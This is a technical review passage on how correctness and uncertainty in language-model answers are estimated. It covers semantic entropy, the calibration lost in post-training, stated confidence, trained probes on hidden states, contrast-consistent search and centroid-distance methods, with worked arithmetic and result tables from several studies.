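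Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted accuracy better than the alternatives they tested, on open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters. It still works reasonably well but no longer clearly beats the alternatives. In Wang and Zhang's tests, with five samples per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.761, while SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far the other samples support the answer actually given, reached 0.783. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, but it promotes a rival method that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features.

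### What post-training does to calibration

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. They typically start with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then train the model to produce replies that people or automatic checks rate highly, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

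Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration through its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training favours the change.

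Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning from tokens to meanings. They prove that a model's confidence in its most common meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. They are easy to learn only if the model can, in effect, predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word.

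Rewards don't have the same effect. If the model in the example earned one point for each right answer, it would earn the most points by giving its favoured answer every time, with a probability of 1.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Post-training worsened calibration for all the proxies measured. The table gives the average ECE.

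| Proxy | Base | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated verbal level | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration became much worse. Most of the loss of calibration came from the training itself, since the post-trained models' ECE for the answer letter was still 0.19 without the chat format. The last three rows are teacher-forced, meaning that the researchers supplied each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked for the model's confidence in it. Three of every four supplied answers were therefore wrong, so a model that reports high confidence in every answer gets a very high ECE.

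Chat format also biases confidence, because it marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. When the same answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average, the stated percentage 18 points higher and the verbal level 27 points higher. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but for answers in the assistant's message it totalled 198% to 315%, depending on the proxy. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

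Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking about it. This reduced ECE on average for every proxy they tested. However, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its confidence falls, even if it falls equally for right and wrong answers. They measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, so their results don't show whether the change also helps rank right answers above wrong ones.

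A simple temperature adjustment can restore some of the lost calibration. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values above 1 flatten the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated on three multiple-choice tests, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three. At that temperature, the 73% for "Sydney" in the earlier example becomes 60%. A single correction could work on all three tests only if RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities and left their relative sizes informative. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature cannot undo.

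Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among repeated answers by sampling 50 answers per question in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, agreement was well calibrated in almost all cases, even for models with under a billion parameters. This calibration is an average over a dataset, so a well-calibrated model can still be confident in a few wrong answers. Many post-trained models were overconfident by the same measure.

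The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between pairs of replies, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is limited evidence because all three versions come from one model, but it fits their theory. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Benchmarks may also contribute to miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who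 optimize for them reward guessing.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which changes what each proxy measures. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that reasoning would make repeated answers miscalibrated, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics did become miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

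Token probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models. These models have often settled on an answer before they write it, so its tokens may be very probable even if the earlier steps were doubtful. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence had a higher AUROC than answer probability in four of seven tests on reasoning models, whereas answer probability had been consistently better in models that didn't reason. The paper attributes this to uncertainty being spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

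Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with self-consistency on three open-weight reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 tasks. With several samples, they averaged the confidence stated in those that gave the majority answer. They also tried a simple combination:

combined score = ½ × self-consistency + ½ × average stated confidence

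| AUROC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining stated confidence with self-consistency over two samples beat either proxy alone with eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, since each requires another full chain of reasoning. The combination does better partly because self-consistency over two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. Del and colleagues also suggest that a single chain of reasoning may already consider and discard several candidate answers, so further samples reveal less than they would in an ordinary model. In a test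 of one of the models with equal numbers of tokens, self-consistency was much weaker when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

### Models that expose only their text

Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their closed models, which leaves stated confidence and repeated answers. Wang and Zhang found that the better choice depends on the model. For GPT-5-mini, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.766, against 0.717 for semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated answers. For the other three models, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.769 to 0.779 against 0.665 to 0.728 for stated confidence. Averaging stated confidence over five samples raised its AUROC to 0.808 across all four models, which means that random variation causes much of the weakness of a single stated confidence.

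The results also depend on the task. On a hard set of questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.76 for stated confidence and P(True), and 0.78 to 0.86 for methods based on repeated answers. P(True) from a Gemini model scored 0.423, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions, too few to show whether self-consistency, stated confidence or P(True) worked best. On competition mathematics, the researchers' program could read a stated confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

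*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of stated confidence on closed models. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, while Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when its stated confidence was higher.

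GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Random guessing is an easy standard for an accurate model to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 beats that by 0.040, much less than its lead over random guessing.

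## How does a trained probe read correctness from a hidden state?

A trained probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability that the answer is right. Researchers fit the weights using answers they have already marked right or wrong. Token probabilities and stated confidence need no marked answers, so when a probe beats them, part of its advantage may come from the training examples rather than the hidden state.

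### Building a probe

Orgad and colleagues followed a fairly standard procedure, which on TriviaQA went like this:

1. Collect questions with known answers, 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
2. Let the model answer each question in its own words, using greedy decoding.
3. Mark the answers. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer before any wrong alternative. Refusals are left out.
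4. Save the model's internal vectors for the tokens of interest at every layer.
5. For each token position, fit one probe per layer on 80% of the training questions, and keep the layer whose probe does best on the other 20%.
6. Measure that probe's AUROC on the test questions.

The fifth step uses separate questions because a 32-layer model has 32 possible probes for each token position, and the best probe's score on the test questions would be partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a model's factual knowledge back to its training data, also picks the layer on a separate development set.

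Each model needs its own probe because the marks apply to one model's answers, and another model would encode the same information differently in its hidden states.

### The formula

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Hidden states in models of about 7 billion parameters often contain 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With w = (1.2, −0.5), b = −0.3 and h = (1.0, 0.4), the total is

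1.2 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.7

and sigmoid(0.7) = 0.67, so the probe gives this answer a 67% chance of being right. Another answer, with h = (0.2, 1.0), has a total of −0.56 and a probability of 0.36.

A program fits the weights by minimizing a loss that adds −ln p for each right answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one. The first answer above would add 0.40 to the loss if it were right and 1.10 if it were wrong. If it was wrong, gradient descent, a simple fitting method, subtracts a multiple of p × h from the weights and the same multiple of p from b. With a multiplier of 0.5, w becomes (0.87, −0.63) and b becomes −0.63, which lowers the probability for this answer from 0.67 to 0.49. The program repeats these adjustments over all the training answers until the total loss stops falling.

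With 4,096 weights and only a few thousand examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. Orgad and colleagues penalized large weights, a standard remedy. The constant b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, so it affects calibration but not AUROC.

### Which token to read

An answer contains many tokens, and earlier researchers had mostly read the hidden state at the last one. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that determine whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", those are the tokens of "Canberra".

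The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. The first two rows show the best result from several variants of each score.

| Proxy | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or logits | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
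| Probe, last token of the response | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. Probing the last token did worse than even probing the end of the question. The best layers were usually in the middle of the network or later.

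Locating the exact answer also helps simpler proxies. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the lowest logit in the whole response had an AUROC of 0.63, while the lowest logit within the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.75. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same tokens. The probe's AUROC is then 0.10 higher than that of logits for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.04 higher for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

For the two base models, the probability of the least likely token in the exact answer did as well as the probe on trivia, or slightly better. This fits the evidence in the previous section that post-training damages token probabilities, though two pairs of models is a small sample. On other tasks, the probe did better even for the base model Mistral-7B. It scored 0.96 on arithmetic problems, against 0.84 for the best token probability score, and 0.89 on sentences with a pronoun to resolve, against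 0.58.

To locate the exact answer in a response, Orgad and colleagues first searched the text automatically for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, and dropped the question if five attempts failed. Right and wrong answers therefore often went through different procedures, and a probe could in principle use any resulting difference in which token counted as the answer's last. A user who doesn't know the right answer would have to use a language model every time. This seems practical, since the four models extracted their own short answers in 95% to 99% of cases.

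### A small network instead of a weighted sum

A logistic regression can use only one direction in the space of hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a more flexible classifier, a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input was still the hidden state from one layer of the language model at a time, at the last token of a statement.

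The dataset contains 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. Most of the false ones, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", use a value from another row of a table. The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. About half the statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

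Using the best layer, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama-2-7B, where accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the information was much easier to extract from the larger models. Azaria and Mitchell chose the best layer using the test results, which slightly inflates these averages, but neighbouring layers were almost as accurate.

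A classifier trained on hidden states can disagree with sequence probability. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", because the first sentence is short and common. The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. It did less well with unusual wording. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, scored 0.05.

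All those statements were teacher-forced. To test the classifier on a model's own writing, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B generate 245 factual claims, which three people checked. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It labeled about 70% of the claims true, but only 49% were. Even the false claims a model writes usually sound plausible, whereas the swapped statements in the training set were often absurd.

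Much of the problem was the 0.5 cutoff. The scores still ranked the same sentences moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. After the researchers chose a new cutoff using 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest was 65% to 71%. These cutoffs averaged between 0.81 and 0.91. A probe trained on supplied statements may need recalibrating before anyone reads its scores on generated answers as probabilities.

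### Training without labels

Relying on answers marked right or wrong is a problem when people can't tell which answers are right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the marks with a rule of logic. A yes-no question can't have both answers, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1.

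The researcher writes each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No". The model reads both versions, and the researcher saves a hidden state from each. The most obvious difference between the two is that one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and the average "No" hidden state from each "No" hidden state.

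A probe of the same form as before then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". CCS chooses the weights to minimize the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term measures inconsistency, which a probe could minimize alone by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term penalizes those uncertain outputs, but without the first term, a probe could minimize it by rating both versions false.

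| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final score for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row.

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate true from false without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each test set and reported the more accurate one, which gives the method a little help from the labels. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels.

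Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one label, averaged 67.2%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the prompt's wording as the accuracy of this method did. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states averaged 83.7%. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the results are only partly evidence about factual knowledge because many of the datasets test other skills, such as judging the tone of a review.

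To test whether CCS could recover the correct answer when the model's output was wrong, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each test question. UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But CCS was reading the part of the network that processes the question. When it read the part that generates the answer, its accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues add that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the false answers.

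The more serious objection is that properties other than truth can also reverse between the two versions. Suppose every question mentions whether a student called Tom thinks the answer is yes or no. Exactly one version of each question then agrees with Tom, so a probe that detected this agreement perfectly would have a loss of 0. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the general point that after CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. The loss doesn't show which property the probe has found, so a researcher still needs some labelled questions to check.

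### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) kept the ordinary logistic regression but changed what it predicts. For each question, they saved a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They used a threshold to split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, and trained the probe to predict each question's group from its saved hidden state.

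The threshold splits the questions into two groups whose entropies are as uniform as possible, measured by squared distance from each group's average. If four questions had entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0, the threshold would fall between 0.2 and 1.8. No step requires correct answers. The ten samples are needed only in training, so the finished probe takes very little compute to run.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, on open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The result for a Llama-2-7B probe on a biomedical dataset had a trivial explanation. The dataset contained many yes-no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ, so the probe could do very well just by recognizing them.

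A better test used TriviaQA's background passages, which contain the answers. Adding the passage to each prompt raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of entropy also fell, even though it was trained on questions without passages. The questions hadn't changed, so the probe must have relied on more than the type of question.

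Kossen and colleagues also compared how well semantic entropy probes and ordinary probes trained on correctness predict whether answers are right. On the kind of questions used in training, the two performed about equally, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. When both were trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. They still did worse than sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy from them.

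One explanation Kossen and colleagues offer is that hidden states should reflect semantic entropy, a property of the model, more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. The correctness marks may also have been noisier, since those for short answers came from a word-overlap score with the weaknesses described earlier. But word overlap can't explain the whole advantage, because it was still 0.06 for Llama-3-70B on one-sentence answers that GPT-4 graded.

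A probe of this kind has the same limits as the target it is trained to predict, so even a perfect one would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

### Reading before the answer

Semantic entropy probes worked almost as well at the end of the question as at the end of the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested in *No Answer Needed* whether a probe can predict correctness that early, using six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe estimates P(I know) from the hidden state at the last token of the question. It measures how far that state lies along the line from the average state for questions the model answered wrongly to the average for those it answered correctly. This method is simpler than logistic regression.

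They chose the layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained the probe on others. They then tested it on more trivia questions and, without retraining, on five other datasets. For comparison, they asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. They also trained a logistic regression using only a separate OpenAI model's vector summary of the question's text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

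| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

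On trivia, the probe beat stated confidence for every model. But the classifier that read only the question's text beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible one based on decision trees beat it for all six. Predicting which trivia questions a model will get right therefore doesn't require access to that model's hidden states. On new subjects, however, the probe nearly always did better than the text classifier. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probe had found something closer to the model's own competence.

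The highest and lowest scores are consistent with the probe measuring confidence. Some of the lowest scores went to questions that models answered with "I don't know", even though the prompt told them to give an answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. All three people are very famous, so the probe may partly measure how well known the subject is.

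On the grade-school word problems, the probes had AUROCs close to chance. The probe for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, was the best on trivia but had an AUROC of 0.499 on these problems. The same probes did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so mathematics as such wasn't the obstacle. A word problem takes several steps, and a model may be unable to predict their outcome before working through them.

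The hidden states did contain some information about correctness on word problems. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on word problems, it classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe therefore failed partly because the direction that separates easy trivia from hard trivia differs from the one that separates easy word problems from hard ones.

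## Can distances between hidden states replace a trained probe?

Distances between hidden states can largely replace a linear probe when labelled examples are available. A researcher averages the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately, then checks which average is closer to a new answer's hidden state. In the fullest comparison, this method ranked answers about as well as a linear probe given the same inputs. Distances that use no labels are less reliable, and some perform close to chance.

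Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe, described in the previous section, was already a rule of this kind because it measured how far a hidden state lay along the line between two averages.

### Two averages and a new answer

The average hidden state of the right answers is called the correct centroid, and the average for the wrong answers is the incorrect centroid. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, turn the distances from the two centroids into a score between 0 and 1:

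score = e^(−distance to correct) ÷ (e^(−distance to correct) + e^(−distance to incorrect))

Suppose hidden states contain only two numbers, the correct centroid is (2, 0), the incorrect centroid is (0, 0), and a new answer's hidden state is (1.5, 1). Then

distance to correct = √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12

distance to incorrect = √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80

and the score is 0.66.

Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the data vary in each direction. If the two coordinates vary independently, it divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance. With a variance of 1 on the first axis and 4 on the second, the distances become √(0.25 + 1/4) = 0.71 and √(2.25 + 1/4) = 1.58, and the score rises to 0.71. The second coordinate now counts for less, because answers differ widely along it anyway. The general formula is

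distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the hidden state, μ is the centroid, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

The difference-of-means method subtracts one centroid from the other, which gives the direction (2, 0), and scores a state by its dot product with that direction. The example state scores 3 and the midpoint between the centroids scores 2, so the state is on the correct-answer side. This method is a linear probe whose weights come from subtraction instead of fitting. A nearest-neighbour rule finds, say, the ten labelled states closest to the new one and counts how many belong to correct answers, so it needs no centroids.

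An early study, *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024), compared hidden states using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of length. The average similarity between two right answers differed from the average between a right and a wrong answer, as did the average between two wrong answers, with p-values below 0.001. But a difference between averages can be statistically reliable and still too small to classify individual answers.

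### When the spread of the data matters

Using Mahalanobis distance in the example changed the score but could not have changed which centroid was nearer. The centroids have the same second coordinate, so that coordinate adds the same amount to both squared distances, whatever its variance. The difference between the squared distances is 2 with either measure (3.25 − 1.25 for ordinary distance and 2.5 − 0.5 for Mahalanobis distance).

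That is why covariance can be useless when right and wrong answers differ only by a shift of their means. It drops out only if both groups have the same spread and the shifted coordinate varies independently of the others. If the spreads differed, the best boundary between the groups would usually be curved. Correlation also matters. Suppose both variances are 1 but the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The same state is now nearer the incorrect centroid, with a Mahalanobis distance of 1.54, than the correct one, at 2.39. When the second coordinate is high, as it is here, the first tends to be fairly high even for a wrong answer, so the value of 1.5 is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

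### Eleven models on common misconceptions

Cho and colleagues tested whether real hidden states are this simple in 11 open-weight models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and supplies right and wrong answers. They read the hidden state at the last token and kept each question entirely in either the training or the test data.

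Before measuring distances, they compressed the hidden states with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the few directions along which the states vary most closely with the right-or-wrong label. The table gives AUROCs after compression to eight dimensions for four of the nine models compared. The convex hull of a group is the smallest region without dents that contains all the group's points.

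| Rule | GPT-2 | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.757 | 0.859 | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Centroid distance | 0.766 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.752 | 0.847 | 0.903 | 0.883 |
| Nearest convex hull | 0.714 | 0.808 | 0.900 | 0.851 |

In Cho and colleagues' results, centroid and Mahalanobis distance came within 0.02 of the linear probe in all nine models. Nearest neighbours fell up to 0.03 short, and the convex hull rule fell 0.02 to 0.05 short. The paper nevertheless claims that every rule came within 0.02.

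Modelling the spread of the hidden states added little. On Qwen2-7B, giving right and wrong answers separate covariance matrices produced an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.913 for centroid distance, a difference well within the variation between test splits. Splitting each group into smaller clusters lowered the AUROC to 0.886 with two clusters and 0.897 with three. Right answers therefore seem to form a single cluster, as do wrong answers, and the two differ mainly in their centres.

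The centroid rule is simple, but it relies on PLS, which is itself fitted using the labels. Without PLS, centroid distance on the full hidden states, after rescaling each coordinate, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91. PLS added 0.03 to 0.08. The linear probe in the table was also restricted to the same eight dimensions. In a separate experiment at each model's best layer, probes for these nine models scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the centroid rule does here, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the centroid rule's own scores varied by up to 0.04 between runs. The close match in the table shows that two averages are enough once the right few dimensions are known, but not that they always equal the best available probe.

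All 11 models did best with 2 to 8 PLS dimensions. A single dimension came within 0.02 to 0.07 of the best result, and using too many worsened performance. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.758 with 3 dimensions to 0.621 with 32, although the 14-billion-parameter model lost only 0.012. Cho and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions mostly carry variation unrelated to correctness, which a classifier trained on few labels overfits. If so, the best number of dimensions depends on the amount of training data as well as on the model. In another test, Qwen2-7B did best with 12 dimensions, though its result with 8 was almost the same.

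The choice of layer mattered much more. With five dimensions, one model's AUROC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best one.

An average is easy to estimate, so the centroid rule needs few labels. On Qwen2-7B it performed as follows.

| Labelled answers | Centroid distance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

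Cho and colleagues also checked whether the rule depended only on the answer's form. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54. Probes trained on the original answers reached 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put". Centroid distance did much better than P(True) on these misconceptions but only matched it on ordinary questions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone transferred poorly to other datasets.

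### Steering, erasure and alignment search

A high AUROC shows that hidden states contain information about correctness. Cho and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention to find out whether that information has any effect and how many dimensions it occupies.

Steering a model means adding a multiple of some direction to its hidden states while it generates text. Without steering, Qwen2-7B got 56% of 617 TruthfulQA questions wrong. Steering along the probe's direction lowered the error rate to 52%, and steering the opposite way raised it to 61%. The difference between the two was 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the difference between steering along the probe's direction and against it ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

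The smallest effect, in Gemma-2-2B, is hard to interpret because steering along a perpendicular direction moved the error rate by 4.5 points the opposite way. The grading was also crude, since a program compared the words in each answer with those in the reference answers. Steering along the probe's direction can change what most of these models write, but this doesn't show how many dimensions are involved or how much the models rely on that direction without steering.

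Concept erasure removes the part of the hidden state that lets a linear classifier separate two groups. In five models, it lowered the AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5. Cho and colleagues conclude that the erased direction is necessary for detection, but the method is designed to make linear classification fail, so this result mostly confirms that the erasure worked. With two labels, erasing a single direction is in theory enough, so the test cannot distinguish a one-dimensional signal from an eight-dimensional one.

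A slower form of erasure removes one predictive direction at a time. After 32 removals, the AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.75. This is hard to reconcile with a signal that occupies at most eight dimensions, unless the method estimated many of the directions badly.

Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of dimensions that can be swapped between a right and a wrong answer to flip the prediction. Cho and colleagues tried sets of 1 to 32 dimensions on five models and got the best AUROC with 1 to 5. They consider this the only one of their tests that limits the number of dimensions with a causal role. But they ran it on stored hidden states, and the prediction that flipped came from a classifier, so the test doesn't directly show what the model would have written. The number of dimensions also made little difference, since every model's AUROC with one dimension was within about 0.01 of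 its best.

### From supplied answers to generated ones

Except in the steering experiments, Cho and colleagues used teacher forcing, supplying both the right and the wrong answers. As with Azaria and Mitchell's statements, these wrong answers may be easier to detect than a model's own errors.

Cho and colleagues measured the difference on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where a program can grade the model's chosen letter exactly. For Qwen2-7B, centroid distance had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on answers the model chose. They also collected free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but didn't report an AUROC because their two automatic graders disagreed too often.

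The choice of comparison matters too. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a direction from fifty labelled questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one. They then averaged these differences and scored new options by their dot product with that average. Subtracting within each question helps cancel features that come from the question rather than the answer.

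Subtracting the wrong options was essential. A direction from "no answer" to "right answer" was much more consistent across questions, but it mainly captured whether any answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, it chose the right option on 27.6% of four-option science questions, barely better than guessing, while the direction that subtracted wrong options did so on 66.5%. Doubling the labelled questions from 50 to 100 brought no improvement, and a logistic regression fitted to the same 50 questions was about equally accurate.

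On five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the models' own probabilities on factual questions, and 38 to 52 points more accurate on TruthfulQA.

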